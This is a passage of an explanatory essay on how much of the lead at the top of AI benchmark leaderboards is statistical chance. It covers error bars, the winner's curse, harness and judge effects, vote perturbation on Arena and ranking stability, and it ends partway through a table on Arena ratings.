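Computer scientists should be less impressed by leaderboards than most buyers are. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight of them for *The Trust Paradox* about how they choose language models for their work. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two were postdoctoral researchers. The team recruited them through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts.

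Seven of the eight relied mainly on other people's recommendations, and one put the share at 90%. Seven also tried models themselves, and several preferred to wait until others had used a new model for a while. One described a cycle in which everybody is amazed by each release and then disappointed.

Sadeghi and colleagues' central finding is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them to make a rough shortlist. One participant compared a ranking to "a prior", a starting guess that later evidence can change. That is a sensible way to treat a small lead, because a model near the top is worth trying, but the results of the trial should count for more than the model's exact rank.

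But the study's counts don't fit the paradox well. Five of the eight participants knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, and only three described using them to filter models. The team showed participants examples of different kinds of leaderboard during the interviews, so some may have formed their opinions then. The counts are better evidence that many researchers ignore leaderboards than that everyone uses them reluctantly.

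The clearest exception was natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. All three participants from this field said that reviewers expect a comparison with state-of-the-art models. The two who studied how people interact with computers and the two who worked on computer systems and privacy felt no such pressure. A researcher who distrusts a ranking may therefore still have to use the top model to get a paper published. One participant said that reviewers sometimes asked why a study hadn't used a larger model, which the university couldn't afford to run.

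All eight participants preferred rankings based on human votes, such as Arena's, to fixed benchmarks. Some found votes easier to interpret. One said the difference between 68% and 72% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, meant nothing to them. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs. They also asked for confidence intervals to help them see when two models are effectively tied.

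The study covered only eight people, so it can't establish how common any of this is, and people don't always describe their own choices accurately. It also can't show where the recommendations came from. If a colleague recommends a model after seeing it at the top of a leaderboard, the ranking has influenced the researcher's choice even though the researcher never looked at the leaderboard.

### From a score to a payment

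None of these studies isolates the effect of a score or a rank on a funding round, a valuation, a share price or a purchase. Commentators often write as if someone had measured this effect. The Decoder, for example, ended its report on FrontierMath by saying test results "play a crucial role in attracting attention and investment", but gave no figures. Branford and Kraft write that labs with record scores gain recognition, downloads, citations and trust. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much a lab would have gained without the record.

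Arena's investors also argue that it is influential. Peter Deng, a partner at the venture capital firm Felicis, called the company "essential infrastructure for every lab and enterprise" in the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. Felicis also wrote that businesses rely on outside evaluation when they decide whether to use AI for important tasks. The firm profits if customers believe this, and it didn't describe a specific decision that a ranking had changed.

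Sales figures alone can't establish whether high benchmark scores attract customers, because better models tend to have both higher scores and more customers. Suppose a lab releases a much better programming model, takes first place on a benchmark and doubles its sales. Customers may have bought the model because they read about the benchmark, or because they tried the model and liked it.

A better test would use cases in which the published score changes but the model doesn't, as happened when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath and when Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro swapped places on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If developers on a service like OpenRouter then moved towards the new leader, that would be good evidence that they were responding to the ranking itself. If they didn't, a lead of a fraction of a point would look much less valuable than it does in the economic models.

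## How much of a small lead is chance

In February 2026 two entries shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, and the next entry had 78.8%. This benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 software projects. For each problem, an AI system has to change the project's code, and automated tests check whether the change fixes the problem. The leaders each solved 396 problems and the third entry solved 394. If the benchmark's makers had happened to pick a different 500 problems, the order could easily have changed.

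### The standard error of one score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions its makers could have asked. A model's true score, *p*, is the share of that pool it would answer correctly. The standard error is the typical gap between the measured score and *p*.

On a random question, the model's mark is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so its average mark is *p*. The variance of a mark is its average squared distance from *p*. That distance is 1 − *p* for a right answer and *p* for a wrong one, so the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). If the questions are independent, their variances add up, and the number of right answers to *N* questions has a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*). The score is that number divided by *N*, which divides the variance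 by *N*². The square root of the result is the standard error:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

Nobody knows *p*, so testers use the measured score instead. For a score of 79.2% on 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.792 × 0.208/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 75.6% to 82.8%.

The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of a real model's score on DROP was three times as large.

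### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models scoring near 79% were tested on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.6 points. Leaderboards usually test models on the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the lead.

Suppose model A solves 396 of 500 tasks and model B solves 392, a lead of 0.8 points. Both solve 364 of the tasks and both fail 76. Of the other 60, A alone solves 32 and B alone solves 28. If a solved task scores 1 and a failed task scores 0, A's score minus B's is +1 on 32 tasks, −1 on 28 and 0 on the remaining 440. The average difference is 4/500, or 0.008. The variance is the average squared difference, 60/500 or 0.12, minus the square of 0.008, which is small enough to ignore. The standard error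 of the lead is √(0.12/500), or about 1.5 points.

A's lead is therefore about half a standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.2 to 3.8 points. If each model were equally likely to win any task they disagree on, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 28 would happen about 70% of the time. A is still slightly more likely to be the better model, but it would need a lead of about three points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

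Companies rarely publish results task by task, so readers usually can't do this calculation, but they can estimate the result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared every pair of models on many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. For two models near 79% on SWE-bench Verified, that is about 1.8 points, slightly more than in the example.

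A small lead on a long test can be better evidence than a larger lead on a short one. In a hypothetical example from Miller, a lead of 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems is statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce it, while a lead of 3.1 points on 164 programming problems isn't. Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. Under plausible assumptions, about 970 questions are enough to detect a true three-point gap four times out of five. By the same formula, a test would need almost 15,000 tasks to detect a true gap of 0.8 points between models A and B as reliably.

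### Running the same test twice

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score when it repeats the same test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst runs of each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

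Setting the randomness to zero didn't solve the problem. Small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change a word, often near the start of an attempt, and the model may then try a quite different solution.

None of these three models was among the best available, but the scores of newer models vary too. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of building and changing web applications, the grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each model's grade typically varied by about 0.025 from run to run. Fable 5's grade varied by only 0.004. Each model was run only three times, so these figures are rough.

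When a model attempts each task once, the standard error of 1.8 points already includes both this kind of luck and luck in the choice of tasks. Averaging several runs reduces the first kind. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36.

### The winner's curse

The calculation for A and B assumes that someone picked those two models before seeing their scores. Headlines are usually about the model with the highest score out of a long list, and that model is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

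If ten models would each solve exactly 78% of the full pool of tasks, chance will still give some of them 76% and others 80% on a test of 500 tasks. If the chance errors are independent across models, the best of the ten will score almost 81% on average. With a hundred such models, the best will average more than 82%, even though all are equally good.

This is called the winner's curse. Researchers first described it in 1971 in auctions of oil leases. Each company estimated how much oil was in the ground, and the highest bidder tended to be the company that had overestimated the most.

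The chance errors in real models' scores aren't independent, because the models tend to fail the same tasks. A hard set of tasks lowers all their scores without favouring any of them. If every pair among the ten models disagreed on only 60 tasks, as A and B do, the winner's score would be about 1.7 points too high on average, compared with 2.9 if the errors were independent. If all ten failed exactly the same tasks, they would tie and the winner's curse would disappear.

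Chance matters much less when one model is far better than the other. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulated two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on a test of 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time, and the winning score was about 1.2 points too high on average. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the better model almost always won, and the winning score was less than 0.01 points too high on average.

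Chance can also produce a series of records, because a record can only go up. If 173 equally good models took the test one after another, the record would rise by luck alone about four times, on average, after the first score.

### Re-ranking a leaderboard 5,000 times

Xu and colleagues then estimated the winner's curse on real leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, they made a table with a row for each of the 500 tasks and a column for each of the 173 entries, which were models combined with particular harnesses. They used it as follows:

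1. Draw a task at random, note the results of all 173 entries on it, and put it back. Do this 268 times. Keeping each task's results together preserves the entries' tendency to fail the same tasks.
2. Score and rank all the entries on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the entry in first place and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. Do the same for every other place.
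4. Repeat the whole process 5,000 times and average the differences for each place.
5. Multiply each average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks contain more chance error than scores on 500.

If we treat the full benchmark as the pool of all possible tasks, each entry's published score is its true score. The entry that ranks first on a sample of tasks drawn from the benchmark usually scores higher on that sample than on the full benchmark. The average difference estimates how much luck adds to the top score.

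In symbols, the correction for place *k* is

*b*(*k*) = √(*m*/*N*) × (1/*B*) × Σ(*s*′ − *s*)

Here *N* is the number of tasks in the benchmark, *m* is the number drawn each time, and *B* is the number of repeats. In each repeat, the entry that comes in place *k* scores *s*′ on the drawn tasks and *s* on the full benchmark. The sum covers all repeats. Xu and colleagues subtract *b*(*k*) from the published score in place *k*.

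They draw 268 tasks, which is 500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down, because drawing 500 would give too much weight to small gaps in the published scores, some of which are due to chance. With fewer tasks, nearly tied entries swap places more often. With far too few, even entries of clearly different ability would swap.

The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the 5,000 rankings, and the third entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also reported a rank interval for each entry that covers at least the middle 80% of its places. Both leaders' intervals run from first to sixth, and the third entry's runs from first to seventh.

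They then grouped the entries into tiers, working down from the top. An entry joins the current tier if at least one place is in both its interval and those of all the entries already there. Otherwise it starts a new tier. The top tier has thirteen entries, whose intervals all include sixth place. The entries in a tier may differ in ability, but the benchmark can't reliably rank them.

### How large the corrections are

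The correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified was 1.12 points. Two entries tied for first, so Xu and colleagues lowered each score by the average of the corrections for first and second place, 0.90 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. Both entries used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, in different harnesses.

The best score on the benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer should claim the state of the art only if its lead is larger than the estimated inflation.

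The comparison is rough, however, because the estimate of 0.9 points describes the leaderboard of February 2026, and earlier leaderboards had fewer entries. Luck had probably inflated the previous record too, so a smaller rise could still be a real improvement. Comparing the rise with the standard error of the paired difference is a more direct test of whether a new entry is better than the old leader. If that error was about 1.5 points, as for A and B, the median rise was only about half a standard error. By that test the proposed rule is too lenient, because a one-point lead would satisfy it but could easily be chance.

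Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 other benchmarks. The correction for first place was more than one point on seven of the 14, and 12 had more than one entry in the top tier. These six show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Correction | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 3.86 points | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 69.0% | 3.07 points | 5 of 7 |
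| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.7% | 1.50 points | 9 of 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 0.90 points | 13 of 173 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 98.2% | 0.18 points | 1 of 7 |
| WildBench, users' requests | 988 | 79.8% | 0.09 points | 2 of 63 |

The two largest corrections are on the two shortest tests. The telecom test has only 114 tasks, but its correction is small because its leader is well ahead. WildBench's correction is small partly because it has the most tasks, and partly because an AI judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and such grades tend to vary less than passes and fails.

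### How far to trust the corrections

Xu and colleagues checked their method in two ways. First, they split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, ranked the entries on one half, and scored the winner on the other. The second half played no part in choosing the winner, so the winner's score on it was not inflated by the winner's curse. They repeated this 200 times for each benchmark. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's two scores differed by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. For SWE-bench Verified, the gap fell from 1.96 points to 0.18.

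The correction worked less well for lower places. Across all the benchmarks, it removed about half of the average error for places two to five. On SWE-bench Verified, it changed the second-place score from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 points too low.

For the second check, they created 100 artificial benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew every entry's true score. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.21. The typical error in a single winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The method can be used to estimate how lucky winners are on average, but not whether a particular winner was lucky.

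The size of the correction also depends on how many tasks are in each draw. With smaller draws on SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place rose from 1.12 points to as much as 1.91. Of the six sizes tested, the chosen one gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks, so the method may have underestimated the inflation where the top entries are close. Where the leader is far ahead, the method can overcorrect. In the simulation with true scores of 50% and 60%, it subtracted about 0.18 points when there was almost no inflation to remove.

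The method treats the 500 tasks as independent random draws from a larger pool, but they came from just 12 projects. A system that handles one project's code well may solve many of its tasks. When the researchers let all the tasks from a project vary together, the correction for first place barely changed, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. When they widened the rank intervals from 80% to 95%, the top tier grew to 24. The estimate that luck adds about a point to the top score is therefore much more reliable than the count of 13.

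The study used recorded results, so it couldn't measure how much the ranking would change if every entry were tested again. It also didn't account for contamination, the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or the possibility that a developer tests several versions privately and submits only the best. These problems could make a leader's score more misleading than the correction suggests.

### Why halving the inflation takes four times the tasks

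A model with a true score of 79.2% will typically score about nine tasks above or below its expected total on a test of 500 tasks, and about 18 above or below on a test of 2,000. The longer test has four times as many tasks, but the error only doubles because good and bad luck partly cancel out. As a share of the test, the error falls by half, from 1.8 percentage points to 0.9.

If the top entries are equally good, the winner's curse shrinks in the same way, because it comes from these errors. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that it inflates the first-place score by about 25.1/√*N* points, where *N* is the number of tasks. Reducing the inflation to one point would take about 630 tasks, to half a point about 2,500, and to a tenth of a point about 63,000, or 126 times as many as the benchmark has now. These figures assume that the same entries compete on the same kind of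 task.

Testers who can't write more tasks can have the models attempt each one several times. This helps most when much of the error comes from chance variation in the models' answers, which Wang found is usually the case in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that score around 50% must differ by about eight points for the gap to be statistically significant after one attempt at each problem, but only by two to four points after many attempts. Repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, even unlimited attempts remove only two-thirds of the variance in a score.

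### Error bars in practice

Researchers have long given warnings like these. Koehn studied significance tests for machine translation systems in 2004. In 2018 Henderson and colleagues found that variation between runs made it hard to interpret reported gains in deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. According to *evalci* (2026), Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many standard language tests were too small to detect the improvements papers claimed. In 2021 Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data and the random starting point of training could change which method won a comparison.

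In 2024, Miller still found error bars "noticeably absent" from most question-and-answer benchmarks. Researchers usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was statistically significant. He named Meta's report on its Llama 3 models and Arena as exceptions.

Nobody seems to have counted how many 2026 launch announcements report uncertainty. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a newsletter post, reported that the leading labs had begun to show error bars more often but still frequently published scores without them. It also cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks used a statistical test. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of a much narrower research area, found that 12 of 27 papers gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results.

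According to the post, when labs do show error bars, the bars nearly always represent one standard error. Such bars are about half as long as those for a 95% confidence interval, so they can make a lead look more certain than it is. Suppose two models score 80% and 84%, each with a standard error of 1.8 points. The bars don't overlap, but without a paired comparison, the four-point lead is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, which is below the usual threshold for significance. The published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software understates them by 40 to 60%.

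Papers sometimes leave out error bars because repeated runs are expensive. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026), a test of programming for graphics processors, ran each model only once for this reason. It gives no error bars but warns readers not to rely on small differences. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, requires at least five attempts at each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

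Outsiders can calculate a rough standard error from a score and the number of tasks, but to repeat a test they need to know how the developer ran it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside tester had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside testers gave an average of 17% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the randomness setting and the maximum length of an answer, and the developers gave none.

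## Experiments that change the test and keep the model

An error bar covers chance variation within one test, with one set of prompts, tools and graders, but not the effect of changing that setup. Researchers can measure that effect by keeping the model fixed, changing one part of the test and seeing how far the score moves. Even a one-point shift matters, because a typical new record on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 beat the old one by 0.8 points.

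### Answer order and prompt wording

The order of the options in a multiple-choice test shouldn't affect the score. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by moving every correct answer on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, to the same letter. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo normally scored about 67%, but it scored 74% when the correct answer was always C and 61% when it was always D.

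No real test puts every answer under one letter, so these are extreme cases. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) made milder changes in *When Benchmarks Are Targets*, such as reordering the options or changing how the software reads the model's choice. Models still moved by up to eight places in the ranking.

Prompt wording can affect scores too, but some of the effect comes from crude grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. Software that looks for an exact phrase marks a right answer wrong if the model words it differently, and some templates make that more likely. When another language model graded the answers, scores varied much less between templates and the models' ranking was more stable.

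### The automatic judge

Judges of this kind have biases too, including one toward longer answers. AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, uses a language model to choose between a model's answer and a reference answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) raised the same GPT-4 model's win rate from about 23% to 64% by telling it to be wordy instead of concise. After they corrected for length, the win rate still ranged from 42% to 52%, a gap far wider than the usual lead at the top.

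Using one judge for every model removes differences between judges. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the company regraded Anthropic's models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, with GPT-5.4 as the judge and an adjustment for length. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%. A judge from another company might have produced a different gap than 2.5 points, and checking this would have taken little effort.

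### The harness and the budget

The harness matters especially when a model works as an agent, because it also controls what the model remembers during a long task. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) gives an early example in which SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, raised the score of an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo by 10.7 points.

A much larger shift, of 37 points, occurred on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI says its harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes don't specifically target this benchmark.

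OpenAI's harness may well be closer to what its customers get. But the company's table compares Astra's 99.9% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and its footnote mentions the special harness only for Astra. Astra would lead by a wide margin with either score, but the harness makes the size of that lead uncertain.

Allowing more attempts or more time also raises scores. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. On another security test, Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

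Safeguards can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. In a copy of Anthropic's results on claudefa.st, Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9%. Astra scores 57.9% in OpenAI's table, which puts it ahead of Fable 5.1 but behind Mythos 5.1.

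### Four launches in one week

In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models and published their scores on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie points out that these scores came from separate evaluations, although they look like a single ranking, and that the companies only partly disclosed the test conditions, which sometimes differed materially.

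The companies tested their own models and took many of their rivals' scores from elsewhere. Google and Meta say that their DeepSWE figures for competitors came from a public leaderboard. The 67.4% that OpenAI reports for Fable 5.1 matches the figure in Anthropic's documentation. Quoting a published score is fine if the conditions are the same, but a company can search for the best settings for its new model and compare the result with a rival's score from an older or less favourable set-up.

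The test is also short. DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 tasks, according to the software company Vellum, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about four points if each model attempts each task once. Muse Spark's lead over Astra equals about one and a half tasks. The eight-point gap between Muse Spark and Fable 5.1 is less likely to be due to chance, but a difference in harness could explain it, since the SWE-agent researchers gained more than eight points from a harness alone.

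Other programming results from that week disagree about Astra and Fable 5.1:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | Astra by 6.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1, main set | 53.3% | 50.9% | Astra by 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | Astra by 2.1 |
| Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 | Fable 5.1 by 3 |

The last row is from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the other three are from OpenAI. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message that told it, among other things, to avoid unnecessary complexity and follow the project's conventions. The company says it didn't optimise the message for the test, but it doesn't report Astra's score without it. Even with the message, Astra scored 0.2 points below the older Fable 5. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which favours models tested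 at more settings because they have more chances to get a high score by luck.

Artificial Analysis is independent of both companies, but its index doesn't isolate the models either, because it ran Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two products. Lee's software scale also put Fable 5.1 ahead by three points, so OpenAI's description of Astra as "the best model for software engineering to date" was at least disputable.

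Scores for the same model also differ between companies' tables. Marie found that Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI lists 70.2% for the offline part of the test, and notes that it used the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. By November, companies were even comparing scores from different tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* warns in a footnote that on CyScenarioBench "each lab's scores are based on unique tasks".

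### Changing a few votes

Arena ranks models by votes instead of a fixed answer key, so the equivalent experiment is to alter some votes and rank the models again. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) did this with 57,477 votes on 64 models from an older Arena dataset.

They used the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength *θ*. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

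*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)))

The software assigns the models the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. The researchers then estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. Other things being equal, removing a vote changes that gap more if the result was surprising, such as a strong model's loss to a weak one. They altered the most influential votes first and recalculated the ranking to confirm the effect.

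Reversing three votes, removing five, or adding nine was enough to change which model ranked first. On MT-Bench, a smaller dataset with expert votes, changing the top model took reversing 46 of the 3,355 votes.

The figure of three mostly means that the top two models were nearly tied, rather than that the ranking is easy to rig. The average model in the dataset took part in about 1,800 comparisons. If each were a coin toss, luck would typically change the model's number of wins by about 21. Three votes are well within that range, so the original data gave little reason to prefer one of the top two models over the other.

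Most of the ranking was much more stable. Thirty random changes barely affected it, and even after 30 reversals chosen to do the most damage, its Kendall's *τ* correlation with the original was about 0.985. Kendall's *τ* is based on how many pairs of models keep their order. With 64 models there are 2,016 pairs, so a *τ* of 0.985 means that only about 15 of them swapped.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which counts a lower-ranked model as overtaking its neighbour only if its whole confidence interval is above the neighbour's. Overtaking then took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Between 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, the number of reversed votes needed rose from one to 12. A leaderboard that reported ties when intervals overlap would therefore be harder to change, though 12 votes is still very few.

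Removing a whole model had wider effects. When the researchers deleted the most influential model and all its votes, which made up 6.2% of the total, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Arena compares many models through shared opponents, so removing an opponent can change the ranking even if the votes between the remaining models stay the same.

### Training on part of a benchmark

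A developer can also change what a score means by training on some of the test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to take first place. They used published scores rather than training any models, raising one model's score to 100% on chosen datasets and leaving all other scores unchanged.

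If the leaderboard uses the average score, the calculation is simple. Suppose there are *m* datasets and the model is Δ points behind the leader on average. List its possible gains from largest to smallest, *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on. The developer needs the smallest *k* for which

*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *Gₖ* ≥ *m*Δ

The researchers repeated this for every model on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a benchmark of reasoning tasks. They also tried three other ways of combining the scores. The table gives the median number of datasets needed.

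| Ranking rule | BBH, 24 tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Under pairwise majority, the winner has to match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a dataset, averaged over all datasets. Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because a good model already beats most others on most tasks, so a perfect score on one more task adds little. Under the average score, the same model can make up a large overall deficit with perfect scores on a few tasks where it does badly.

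These medians are reassuring about weak models, but a close rival could take first place much more easily. A model one point behind on BBH's average needs 24 more points in total across the tasks. It can gain them all on a single task if its score on that task is 76% or less and training raises it to 100%. Consistent with this, about 44 of the study's 4,507 BBH models (1%) could have taken first place under the average score by training on five tasks or fewer. About half as many could have done so under mean win rate.

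A model actually trained on leaked questions would usually score below 100%, and the training could make it worse at other tasks, as Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge. A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, and a tiny change in score can move it past many close rivals. The Stanford University team behind the HELM benchmark suite cited both problems when it chose the average score for a new leaderboard in 2025.

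### When rankings survive a new test

The best-known replication of a benchmark gives a more hopeful result. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in much the same order, and those that had improved most on the old test had also improved on the new one. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the fall to subtle differences in how the original and new images had been selected.

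Moritz Hardt argues from such results that rankings can be trustworthy where absolute scores are not. He and Salaudeen tested this further in *ImageNot* (2024), using a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different from it. They retrained the main types of model from the ImageNet years on the new data, and the models ranked in exactly the same order as they had on ImageNet.

A simple equation shows why this can happen. Write a model's score on a new test as

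*s* = *a* + *c* + *u*

where *a* is its score on the old test, *c* is a shift that affects every model equally, and *u* is a shift peculiar to that model. When we subtract one model's score from another's, *c* disappears. A test can become 12 points harder for everyone without changing the order. The order is at risk only if the *u* terms are large compared with the gap between the models.

A new test often reverses small gaps between models. If *u* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points and is independent for each model, a one-point lead survives the new test only about 64% of the time, while a five-point lead survives about 96% of the time. On the original ImageNet test, PNASNet had the best score, 82.9%, and NASNet was fourth with 82.5%. On the new photographs both scored 72.2% after rounding, but NASNet ranked first and PNASNet third. AlexNet, more than 25 points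 behind on the original test, remained near the bottom.

So Hardt's argument supports the broad ranking of the models, which is much more than critics of benchmarks sometimes accept, but it gives little support to an announcement based on a half-point gain.

Language models are a harder case because AI companies choose their own training data, whereas nearly all the ImageNet models learned from the same set. Some companies' data may resemble the test more than others', which makes *u* larger. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports results on about 1,200 new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models lost very little. A model that lost eight points could easily fall behind one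 that had scored several points lower on GSM8K.

OpenAI ran a more recent check of this kind on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. Worried that models had seen the older flaws in training, OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on the new one, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Astra still ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol, as Hardt would expect. The size of the drop isn't a measure of memorisation, though, because the new flaws may be harder and some may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules.

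The September launch tables also allow a rough test of the argument. On AutomationBench, a test of office work, Anthropic's table listed scores of 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for Sol, while Meta's listed 50.3% and 46.7%, according to Marie. Both scores were more than 23 points higher in Meta's table, but Opus 5's lead was only 3.6 points, compared with 7.3 in Anthropic's. If a change of set-up can move the gap between two models by almost four points, it could also reverse a one-point lead.

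One remedy for differences in training, which Chen and colleagues considered, is to give every model the same preparation before the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that rankings on different benchmarks agreed much better after this preparation. Outsiders can train open-weight models this way freely, but they can't train Astra or Fable 5.1 unless OpenAI and Anthropic let them.

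## The audit of Chatbot Arena and the operator's reply

Arena's users write their own prompts and there is no answer key, so a lab can't memorise the answers. It can, however, test many versions of a model on those users before choosing one to release. In April 2025 a group of researchers accused Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, of letting a few large companies do this privately and publish only their best result.

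### How votes become ratings

Arena's users can vote for either answer or declare a tie, and they learn the models' names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the website turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used in their experiment.

Unlike a simple count of wins, this method doesn't favour models that happened to face weak opponents. If model A gets 64% of the votes against B, and B gets 64% against C, the method predicts that A would get 76% against C, even if A and C are never compared directly.

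Arena's scale is the one used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. On that scale, the Bradley–Terry formula for the leader's share of the votes, with a lead of *d* points, becomes:

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Lead in points | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
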